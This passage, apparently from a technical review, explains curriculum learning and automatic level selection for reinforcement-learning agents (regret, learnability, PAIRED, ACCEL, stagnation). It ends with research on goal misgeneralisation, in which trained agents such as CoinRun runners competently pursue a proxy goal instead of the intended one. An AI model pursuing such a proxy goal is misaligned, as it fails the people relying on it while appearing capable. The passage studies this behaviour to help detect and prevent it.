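- If it covered less than half the distance that its commanded speed required, it moved down a level.
- If it solved the highest level, it went to a random one, so that it wouldn't forget the easier levels.

After 500 network updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, but learning to climb stairs took longer. After 1,000 updates, they had reached the top level on every terrain. Training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the final policy climbed 20 cm steps in simulation almost every time.

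Rudin and colleagues call it essential to start on easier terrain, but they don't report training on the same task without this curriculum. In a separate experiment that varied the number of robots, they lowered the highest steps and trained on all difficulties from the start, and the robots still learned. The curriculum may be necessary only when the terrain is hard enough.

Other teams did remove or replace the curriculum. In *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain* (2020), a two-legged robot did worse or failed to learn when any part of its staged training was missing. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), robots that trained on all terrains from the start reached lower levels in training and succeeded less often afterwards than robots that first practised on basic terrains. The second result is harder to interpret, because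 only the staged robots had trained with sensor noise.

A hand-made curriculum can also narrow what the agent experiences. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a curriculum in which robots approached each obstacle along a single fixed route with an adaptive one that chose routes to suit the robot's current ability. The adaptive version improved success by 18.5% on the hardest terrain and by up to 39.7% when robots approached the same type of obstacle from different directions. On another map, it improved success by 56.3% over random routes. For the cup robot, each stage should therefore vary the direction of approach, the cup and the lighting, even while the task stays easy.

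### Why order matters less for labelled pictures

Curricula have a much weaker record in supervised learning. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked the images by difficulty, started training on some of them and added the rest on a schedule. They tried each of 180 schedules with the easiest images first, the hardest first and in random order. With ordinary training times, none beat standard training by more than chance would explain, and the three orders did about equally well.

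Easy-first order did help when training was very short, such as a single pass through the pictures. It also helped when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. Some of the best schedules there never reached the wrongly labelled pictures, so the benefit came from leaving out bad data rather than from the order of the good data.

These results are compatible with the robot experiments because a classifier is given the correct label for every picture, so it can learn from even a hard picture at the first training step. A robot that never reaches the cup gets zero reward whatever it tries, so it can't learn from the hard level which actions are better. Stages should therefore help most when an agent would otherwise almost never succeed, and help little when reward is frequent or when a random mixture already includes plenty of easy levels.

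*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. Its maze agents began in empty rooms, and each time an agent solved a room, the method added one to five blocks, up to a total of 60. After 20,000 updates, these agents solved 99.4% of random mazes, compared with 95.0% for agents trained on random mazes throughout. On rough ground, a simulated two-legged walker trained in stages solved 11% of random terrains, compared with 1% for a walker trained without stages. The walker's curriculum switched to an adaptive method partway through. In both worlds, the staged agents also practised on a different mixture of levels from the agents they were compared with, so order alone may not explain either gap.

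Stages can also make training steadier without improving the best result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) found that random order usually matched the curriculum's best score when a language model was learning to design neural networks. But results under random order varied more during training, and at one point none of the model's 15 designs worked.

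### What an agent keeps from its first stage

Early training can also affect which goals an agent pursues. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small mazes. The agent saw an image of the whole maze and received a reward for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a small penalty for each step that didn't reach the object.

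Brown and Young trained 12 agents from scratch, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. Each stage lasted three million steps in constantly changing mazes. Afterwards, they tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape the agent had never seen. They ran 100 mazes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

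Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score V, as in chess ratings, so that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's favourite in the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including 190 whose training mazes also contained an unrewarded object.

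The 108 agents without such objects showed several effects of their training history:

- Values from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.
- A shared feature grew stronger and blocked a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
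- When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the result considerably. Crosses often mattered much less to an agent if they came second. When the goals shared nothing, order had no strong effect.

Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

The blocking occurs because an agent that already goes to red things will reach a red cross and collect its reward without noticing the shape, and so has little reason to learn about crosses. Some agents' scores did not drop when the second stage began. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts food.

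Brown and Young turned this into a model called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its list of training goals. Let φ list an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others. Let w be ten hidden values that change in training, and let S be a fixed table of numbers that describes how noticeable each feature is and how easily the agent confuses it with others. The value of an object is

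v = φ · Sw

and the chance that the agent goes to it, when it is the only object, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a limit, 1/τ. If w₀ holds the hidden values before a stage, then at the end of the stage

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The bracket contains the value still missing from the goal, and the rest of the formula divides it among the goal's features. In a simplified case, all features are equally noticeable, the agent never confuses them, the hidden values start at 0 and the limit is 1. The formula then gives these values:

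| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Training on the red diamond first gives a red cross a value of 0.5, because it is also red. The second stage adds only the missing 0.5, split equally between red and cross. If training starts with the blue diamond instead, a red cross is worth 0 at first and gains its full value in the second stage. Blue and diamond keep their values because nothing in the second stage changes them.

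The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting every outcome equally often. A version given only the last stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. But a version given both goals without their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153. On average, then, the choice of training goals matters much more than their order.

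This is a toy setting with one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so any single comparison could be due to chance, though the averages over many agents are more reliable. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Brown and Young hope eventually to predict the values of language models trained in several stages, but those models begin with far richer training than these agents had.

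Persistence may also be weaker when later training works against the earlier preference. For 88 of the 96 two-stage agents, the second goal was a different object and the first never appeared in the second stage, so preferring it didn't reduce their reward. (The other eight had the same goal in both stages.) In the model, an unrewarded object's features lose value when it appears beside the goal. If the cup robot first learns to fetch red mugs and later has to fetch bowls, the designer should use bowls of many colours and leave some red mugs in view. Otherwise the robot may learn to fetch red things, and nobody would notice this proxy goal as long as all the bowls were red.

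### Mixing old levels with new ones

Strict stages also risk forgetting, in which new practice damages an older skill. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, saw this in a simulated ANYmal robot that had to run at up to 4 m/s. A simple curriculum steadily raised the top speed. The robot soon learned to move at low speeds, but got much worse at it once the curriculum added high speeds to the mix. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many failures at high speed, which affected the network's updates just as practice at low speed became rarer.

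Forgetting is compatible with the persistence that Brown and Young found. Fast and slow running use the same legs and much of the same network, so failed attempts at one can disturb the other. The maze agents moved on to a different object, so the second stage never tested their preference for the first one and did little to disturb it.

A network can also get worse at learning new things as training continues, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Brown and Young cite work that links it to dormant neurons, units that have stopped contributing. They also cite evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent's earliest data can disproportionately influence what it learns later. A long first stage can therefore impair later learning even if the agent forgets nothing. When each collection contained very varied tasks, Seth and colleagues' agents, described earlier, kept improving on the first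 collection but stopped getting better at adapting to new ones.

Interleaved training mixes all levels from the start, so no goal has the advantage of coming first, and easy levels keep appearing. If the simplified model above alternates between red diamonds and red crosses in small steps, red ends at 0.67 and both shapes at 0.33. Brown and Young didn't train agents this way, so this result is only what their model implies.

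When Li and colleagues chose speeds uniformly, the robot wasted part of its training on speeds where it always failed. The best-performing method in their tests shifted practice towards speeds where reward was rising, and returned to easier speeds when progress at the hardest speeds stalled.

A designer can get much of both benefits by adding harder levels without removing the easy ones. Rudin and colleagues do this by sending successful robots back to random levels. Liu and Chen keep starting new sequences from empty rooms, which an agent passes quickly if it can still solve them. Akkaya and colleagues widened the ranges for the robot hand but kept the original values in the mixture. After the cup robot has learned to open cupboards, some of its episodes should still begin with the cup in plain sight.

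### Separating order from extra practice

Agents trained in stages often get more training as well as a different order of tasks. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calls a comparison weak if it ignores the time spent on earlier stages and strong if it counts that time. In an invented example, a robot practises for two million steps on easy levels, then reaches 80% success on hard ones after another million. A second robot trains only on hard levels and reaches the same success rate after 2.5 million steps. The stages saved 1.5 million steps by the weak measure but added half a million by the strong one. The weak measure makes sense only if the early training already exists or will be reused for many later tasks.

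To isolate the effect of order, the designer has to give every agent the same levels and the same amount of practice in each. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares easy-first, hard-first and random order for language models learning mathematics, keeping the data, training budget and optimiser fixed. In reinforcement learning, agents gather their own data, so the designer can equalise only the levels and the number of steps. If a curriculum promotes agents when they succeed, the designer can record which levels one agent practised and for how long, then give a new agent the same list in shuffled order.

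Testing whether the order of examples matters requires a control for the schedule on which they are added. Wu and colleagues trained some classifiers on pictures in random order, starting with a small set and adding more at the same rate as in easy-first training. In the shortest training runs, these classifiers beat those trained the standard way, so comparing easy-first training only with standard training would have credited some of the schedule's benefit to the order.

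Brown and Young's reversed pairs are a particularly clean test of order, because both agents in a pair train on the same two goals for three million steps each. Comparing a two-stage agent with a one-stage agent would mix the effect of a second goal with the effect of twice as much training.

Finally, a fair comparison gives the standard method as many tries as the curriculum. The best of 180 schedules will usually beat one ordinary run by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore also took the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, and the apparent advantage of their curricula disappeared.

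## Letting an algorithm choose the next level

A hand-made curriculum depends on a person's guess about what an agent will find difficult. An algorithm can use the agent's results instead. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The designer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of the walls and goal in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the agent's training levels.

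Training can be treated as a game in which the agent picks a policy π and a level chooser picks a level θ. Domain randomisation is the simplest chooser, because it ignores the agent's performance. Other choosers differ in what they maximise.

### Difficulty and regret

An obvious strategy is to pick the level where the agent does worst. Suppose the cup robot can train in three kitchens (invented figures):

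| Kitchen | Best possible success rate | Robot's success rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cup in a closed cupboard | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| No cup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A chooser that looks for the lowest success rate always picks the kitchen without a cup, where the robot can't learn anything. In mazes, such a chooser tends to wall off the goal. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy for that level, π*_θ:

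regret(π, θ) = V(π*_θ, θ) − V(π, θ)

Regret is zero on an impossible level, because even the best policy fails there, and close to zero on a level the robot has mastered. The algorithm therefore picks the level with the closed cupboard, where the robot does badly but could do well.

If neither side can improve its play, the agent has a minimax regret policy, which solves

min over π of (max over θ of regret(π, θ))

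Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy whose largest shortfall in any level is as small as possible will succeed in every solvable level under two conditions. First, a single policy must be able to succeed in all of those levels. Second, the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the range of returns among successes and the range among failures.

The usual maze reward violates the second condition. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0. Suppose there are only two mazes and two policies. Policy A solves both mazes but is so slow in the first that it earns 0.1 instead of 1, a regret of 0.9. Policy B is perfect in the first maze and fails the second, where the best possible return is 0.5. Its largest regret is 0.5, so B is the better policy by minimax regret even though A solves more mazes. The theorem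 also describes only the end of the game, which training is not guaranteed to reach.

### From POET to ACCEL

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, appeared in 2019, before the field had its current name. It trains a population of simulated two-legged walkers, each paired with its own terrain:

1. Make slightly altered copies of existing terrains, for example with wider gaps.
2. Test the walkers on the copies, and discard terrains that are too easy or too hard according to thresholds set by hand.
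3. Train each walker on its own terrain.
4. From time to time, replace a walker if one from another terrain does better in its place.

POET solved terrains that its inventors could not solve by training a walker directly on them. Dennis and colleagues object that it uses a lot of computation to test terrains it then discards, and that its inventors did not study transfer to new environments.

Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, replaces the thresholds with a second agent:

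1. A generator network builds a level.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play it several times.
3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return serves as an estimate of regret.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If a level is impossible, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. Once the protagonist can solve easy levels, the generator has to build harder ones to get any reward. In unfamiliar test environments designed by people, protagonists trained this way did better than agents trained on random levels or on levels chosen to minimise their reward.

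However, the generator is hard to train because it places many pieces before receiving a single score for the whole level. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that in a car-racing game PAIRED often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED competitive with later methods by rewarding the networks for more random choices and having one agent imitate the other.

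Prioritised level replay, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no generator network. It combines random levels with a memory:

1. With a fixed probability, replay a stored level. Otherwise, draw a new random one.
2. Let the agent play the level and learn from it.
3. Estimate the agent's regret there, and store the level if the estimate is high enough.
4. When choosing what to replay, favour levels with high scores and levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date.

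In Procgen, this reduced the generalisation gap in 7 of the 16 games compared with sampling the training levels uniformly.

The robust version, also from 2021, changes only the second step. The agent still plays new random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it learns only from replayed ones. Although this discards usable experience, it gives the algorithm full control over what the agent learns from, as the minimax regret argument requires. In the car-racing game, the random tracks the algorithm picked looked more like real circuits, such as the Nürburgring, than typical random tracks did.

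Both versions depend on the random generator for useful levels. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also edits levels it has just replayed and stores the edited copies that have high estimated regret. Jiang shows that simple mazes and terrains become complicated over many such edits. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested edits alone, starting from one-step tasks in single rooms containing one object. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents that had a varied supply of random levels from the start.

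### Regret without the best policy

All regret-based methods share a problem: nobody knows the best policy for each level. Replay methods usually rely on a value function, V̂(s), which is the network's own prediction of the return it will get from state s onwards. Two estimates are common:

MaxMC = average over steps t of (R_max − V̂(s_t))

PVL = average over steps t of max(0, A_t)

R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. A_t estimates how much higher the return after step t was than the network had predicted.

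In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain how each estimate can miss difficult levels. PVL counts only results that are better than expected, while a difficult level mostly produces results that are worse. MaxMC works only if the agent has done well in the level at least once. PAIRED's estimate depends on the antagonist, which trains on the same levels as the protagonist. If neither has learned to use a key, both fail at a locked door and the estimated regret is zero.

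In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested MaxMC and PVL in JaxNav, a simulated world where a robot on wheels uses distance sensors to find its way to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, although regret should fall as the robot gets better at a level. PVL was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes these errors, because a robot that senses only its surroundings can't predict well whether it will reach the goal.

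### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose a score that doesn't use the value function. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is

p(1 − p)

The first factor is the agent's chance of a success it can learn from, and the second is its room for improvement. Their product is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

The table compares this score with regret for five levels. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. The last column gives the average MaxMC score after one attempt, for an agent that can't tell the levels apart and always predicts a return of 0.5.

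| Success rate | True regret | Learnability | MaxMC with poor predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 if impossible, 1 if solvable | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the algorithm can keep two levels for replay and the first level is impossible. Ranking by true regret keeps the levels with success rates of 0.1 and 0.5. Ranking by learnability keeps the 0.5 level and either of its neighbours, which are tied. Ranking by MaxMC keeps the two easiest, including one that the agent always solves. After many attempts at each level, R_max would be 1 in every level except the first, and MaxMC would give the other four the same score. If the predictions were also accurate, MaxMC would instead match true regret in those four.

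If the first level is solvable but the agent has never solved it, true regret ranks it highest, while its learnability score is zero. Skipping the level does little harm at that point because the agent never gets a reward there, but the algorithm has to check the level again later.

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, tested the current agent on 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates and trained it only on the 100 with the highest learnability. The selected levels had an average learnability of 0.22 and an average success rate of 59%. The levels stored by prioritised level replay and ACCEL had an average learnability between 0.01 and 0.02, hardly better than the 0.01 of random levels. Their average success rates were between 84% and 97%, so most of the levels these methods replayed were ones the agent could already solve.

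Rutherford and colleagues apply the score only to deterministic worlds where an episode either succeeds or fails. Measuring p also takes many extra episodes, which was practical in their very fast simulators but would not be on a physical robot.

### A better estimate, and levels built during play

Mead and colleagues keep regret as the target and try to estimate it better. Leaving out discounts, their starting point is that in a deterministic world

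regret ≥ max over k of [reward in the first k steps + V(s_k)] − V(s₀)

where V is the true value of the agent's policy. If the agent reached a promising state once, the best policy could reach it too, so it must do at least as well as the agent would do from there.

For example, suppose an agent's expected return is 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.8 once it has picked up a key, but it then gets lost and earns nothing. Its regret is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Mead and colleagues' score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), subtracts the return the agent went on to earn from its highest expected return, which gives 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 over the whole episode. It then averages such drops over shorter and longer stretches of the episode. Since V̂ may overestimate returns on impossible levels, MNA sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

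DEGen revives PAIRED's idea of a generator network but builds each level while the agent explores it. The agent sees a 5 × 5 patch of the maze, and the generator fills in squares only as they come into view. The generator therefore gets feedback on each part of the level instead of one score at the end, and it doesn't waste choices on squares the agent never sees.

Mead and colleagues compared these methods in ordinary mazes, mazes with a key and a locked door, and a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent can usually ignore the key in random training mazes but needs it in the test mazes. The table gives percentage success rates on human-designed test levels, averaged over eight training runs.

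| Method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| Level replay with PVL | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| Level replay with MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 96 | 93 | 49 |

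A generator that built the whole maze in advance, also with MNA, reached 34% in ordinary mazes and 8% in mazes with a key, so building levels during play made a large difference. DEGen's advantage over the replay methods grew with the size of the training mazes. When the training mazes had a key and measured 21 × 21 squares, DEGen scored 80%, compared with 43% for level replay and 31% for ACCEL, both using MNA. In larger mazes, random generation less often produces a level where the agent needs the key.

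MNA isn't always the better estimate. In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues suggest that most solvable random Sokoban levels are already hard, so picking out the hardest ones helps less. DEGen is slow, taking about 26 hours per training run in ordinary mazes, compared with 11 for random sampling, 7 for level replay and 6 for ACCEL. It also requires a simple rule for which parts of a level the agent can see, which is easy to write for a grid but much harder for a furnished room with a moving camera.

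### Does careful choice beat random sampling?

The table also supports a long-standing objection that properly tuned random sampling does as well as many of these methods. In mazes with a key, random sampling beat level replay with either of the older estimates by a wide margin. Rutherford and colleagues tuned their learning algorithm for random sampling before comparing methods. When four JaxNav robots shared a space, none of the earlier level-choosing methods they tested beat random sampling. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates.

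That comparison slightly favours random sampling, because every method inherited learning settings tuned for it, although the researchers tuned each method's own settings too. They also argue that average success is the wrong measure for methods meant to prevent rare failures. They therefore measured each agent on its own worst levels:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are known to be solvable.
2. Let the agent play each one ten times, and pick out the α% where it does worst.
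3. Play those levels again and report the average success rate.

The replay in the last step matters because some levels look bad only through bad luck. On this measure, with one robot, Sampling for Learnability did better than random sampling and the earlier methods across a wide range of α. It got fewer training updates to make up for the time it spent testing levels, so extra computation doesn't explain the advantage.

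Another of their experiments suggests that poor estimates of regret, rather than the use of regret itself, held the earlier methods back. The experiment scored levels by 1 − p but sampled only solvable ones, which makes the score close to true regret. This version did about as well as Sampling for Learnability. When unsolvable levels were allowed, it did badly because it kept choosing them.

Random sampling also depends on the generator producing enough useful levels. Generators for ordinary mazes do, and in JaxNav the agents solved most random levels whichever method had trained them. In Sokoban, one unreachable box makes a level impossible, and agents trained on random levels solved none of the test levels. The independently drawn tasks and levels in Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' work are a similar case. A designer can therefore check a sample of random levels before choosing a method.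 If the agent learns from many of them, well-tuned random sampling is a strong baseline, and a more complicated method has to beat it with the same amount of compute.

### When regret can't fall any further

An algorithm that chooses levels by their regret can choose badly even if it knows the regret exactly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a corridor that ends in a T-junction, with the goal at the left end in one level and the right end in another. The agent gets 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one, and it has no information about which is correct. Its best strategy across both levels is to guess, which earns 0 on average. The best policy for each level earns 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both, and training can't reduce it.

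Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9. Regret there can't exceed 0.9, so an algorithm that picks levels to maximise regret keeps choosing the T-junctions. An agent that fails every ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret comes from the T-junctions and is 1 whether or not it solves the mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

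They confirmed it in experiments where the algorithm used the true regret to choose levels. In one game, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed which lever was correct, while others hid this and had rewards and penalties ten times as large. Robust level replay trained its agent almost entirely on the levels that hid the answer, where a guess is right one time in 64. The agent then failed even on levels that showed the correct lever.

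Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds. It first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels, and starts a new round with levels that the agent can tell apart from them. In the lever game, the agent still guessed when the answer was hidden, but always chose correctly when the answer was visible. In a test with simulated robots, some levels required walking and others required an arbitrary action that the robot had no way of knowing. A four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi scored 257 at walking, compared with −50 after robust level replay.

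Beukman and colleagues built these worlds to cause stagnation, and acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason may be that crude estimates of regret don't reliably pick out the levels where regret can't be reduced further. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

Learnability only partly protects against levels where the agent can only guess. An agent that guesses at the T-junction succeeds half the time, which gives the level the highest possible score. With 64 hidden levers, p(1 − p) is only about 0.015, so the algorithm would choose other levels. A similar trap for the cup robot would be two identical closed cupboards and permission to open only one. Letting the robot open the second cupboard after a wrong guess removes the unavoidable failure and also teaches it to keep looking.

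### Agents that lose the ability to learn

A level can also stay at the top of the list because the agent has become worse at learning. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues studied this in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), using Kinetix, a world of generated physics puzzles made from shapes, joints and thrusters. Their small levels have up to seven shapes and one joint, and their large ones up to 16 shapes and six joints. Most agents trained for two billion steps, with five runs per setting.

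Agents trained with prioritised level replay did worst in the large levels. Their networks' weights grew throughout training, and their value functions got worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out. Since replay scores depend on the value function, this can also affect which levels the agent sees next. In large levels, PVL remained high although learnability and success were low. This resembles regret stagnation, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues didn't establish that the remaining regret was unavoidable. They treat PVL as the measure of replay priority, but they list MaxMC in their settings as the score used to choose levels, so the mismatch between replay priority and learnability may be less direct than they suggest.

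They then changed the learner without changing how levels were chosen. One change, weight clipping, resets any weight that exceeds a fixed limit to that limit after each update. The other makes the value function predict probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of a single number, so that one large error has less influence. Together, the two changes improved results with level replay, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability. In the large levels, clipping alone did about as well as the two combined.

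The length of training affected the comparison. When training in small levels continued from two to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's return fell, while the stabilised agent kept improving. A short experiment could therefore miss this problem, and researchers who see it in a longer one could blame the level chooser for a fault in the learner.

The changes also helped agents trained on random levels, so adaptive choice isn't the only cause of the problem. All the experiments used one learning algorithm in one family of worlds. Still, the changes are worth trying before redesigning a curriculum, because they need no extra practice and worked with 128 parallel copies of the world as well as with the usual 2,048.

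### When the agent can visit only a few levels

Most of these methods assume an almost unlimited supply of levels. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, allow each agent only 50. Their method, SHED, trains a separate network, the teacher, to make good use of them:

1. Test the agent on a fixed set of 10 to 15 levels, and give the teacher the list of scores.
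2. Let the teacher choose the settings of the next level, such as gravity and wind.
3. Train the agent there and test it again.
4. Reward the teacher for the total improvement, minus a penalty if the agent improved much more on some test levels than on others.

After 50 levels, a new agent starts from scratch while the same teacher continues. Because the teacher has so few examples to learn from, it also trains on artificial ones. A generative model learns how agents' scores tend to change after training in a given level, then produces more examples of these changes.

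Li and colleagues tested SHED on landing a spacecraft, walking over rough ground and finding a way through mazes, with five runs each. Its agents did better on unfamiliar levels than those trained with random sampling, PAIRED or ACCEL. Without the artificial examples, SHED only matched ACCEL in landing and mazes. But these conditions put ACCEL at a disadvantage because each agent got only 1,000 training updates. ACCEL's original experiments used 30,000, which gave its edits much more time to build up useful levels.

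The limit of 50 levels also excludes the levels used to train the teacher and the episodes used to test the agent. Training the teacher took about 2,500 levels, so a company that trains a single robot would save nothing. If it trained 100 robots, the teacher would add about 25 levels to each robot's 50. The agent also has to repeat the 10 to 15 test levels after every training level, for a total of at least 500 test episodes per agent. In real kitchens, those tests might take longer than the training.

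Li and colleagues suggest training the teacher in simulation and then using it to choose real training environments. This would work only if robots improve in a similar way in both settings, which the researchers haven't tested. A team could check this by training a few robots in real kitchens and comparing the changes in their scores with the generative model's predictions.

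## Testing which goal the agent has learned

An agent may never learn the intended goal, even if an algorithm keeps finding harder levels and the agent keeps getting better at them. If the cup is by the sink in every training kitchen, a robot that goes to the sink and grasps whatever is there earns full reward. The mistake appears only when the cup is somewhere else, such as on the table.

### Lack of skill or the wrong goal

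Two robots may fail to fetch that cup for different reasons. One lacks a skill and gets stuck behind an unfamiliar chair. The other drives smoothly around the chair, closes its gripper on nothing at the sink and returns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second kind of failure, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, goal misgeneralisation. They think it might be more dangerous than a lack of skill, because an incapable agent causes only accidents, while a capable one can do a great deal in pursuit of the wrong goal.

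Their definition covers an agent that earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = average of p(τ | R) over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = average of p(τ | d) over fixed rules d

Both averages weight each candidate by its prior plausibility. A fixed rule reacts only to what is directly ahead, for example by turning left at a wall. If the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device, the agent has the wrong goal. The researchers tested the calculation on program-generated paths in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a path leading straight to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

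In most worlds, nobody can list all the possible goals or say how plausible each one is, so researchers usually separate two possible goals and count how often the agent reaches each.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, where earlier experiments had shown that thousands of levels prevent memorisation. Their agents trained on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation.

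The 100,000 levels varied in their obstacles, so an agent that jumped badly lost reward, and training could improve its jumping. But ignoring the coin never reduced the agent's reward. Varied obstacles may even be necessary for this failure, because an agent that had only memorised a few levels would not be capable enough in new ones to pursue any goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers measured how often agents would run into an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin in training reached the visible coin more often than that, so they weren't ignoring it completely.

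An agent that runs to the end could have learned either to move right or to reach the wall behind the coin. To test which, the researchers let an agent pass through the wall, and it kept running right in all 114 cases. Yet its value function was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was missing. A designer therefore can't rely on the value function to show which goal the agent will pursue.

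### Corners, colours and keys

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, and these agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Moving the cup a few centimetres along the counter may therefore do little to teach the robot to look for cups.

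Another maze experiment tested whether an agent had learned to seek a colour or a shape. The agent trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Both choices fit the training reward equally well, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

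In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents chose by colour rather than shape. They noticed that shrinking the game's images for the network erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. After they fixed this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, some agents chose the line and others the gem, even though their training differed only in the random seed.

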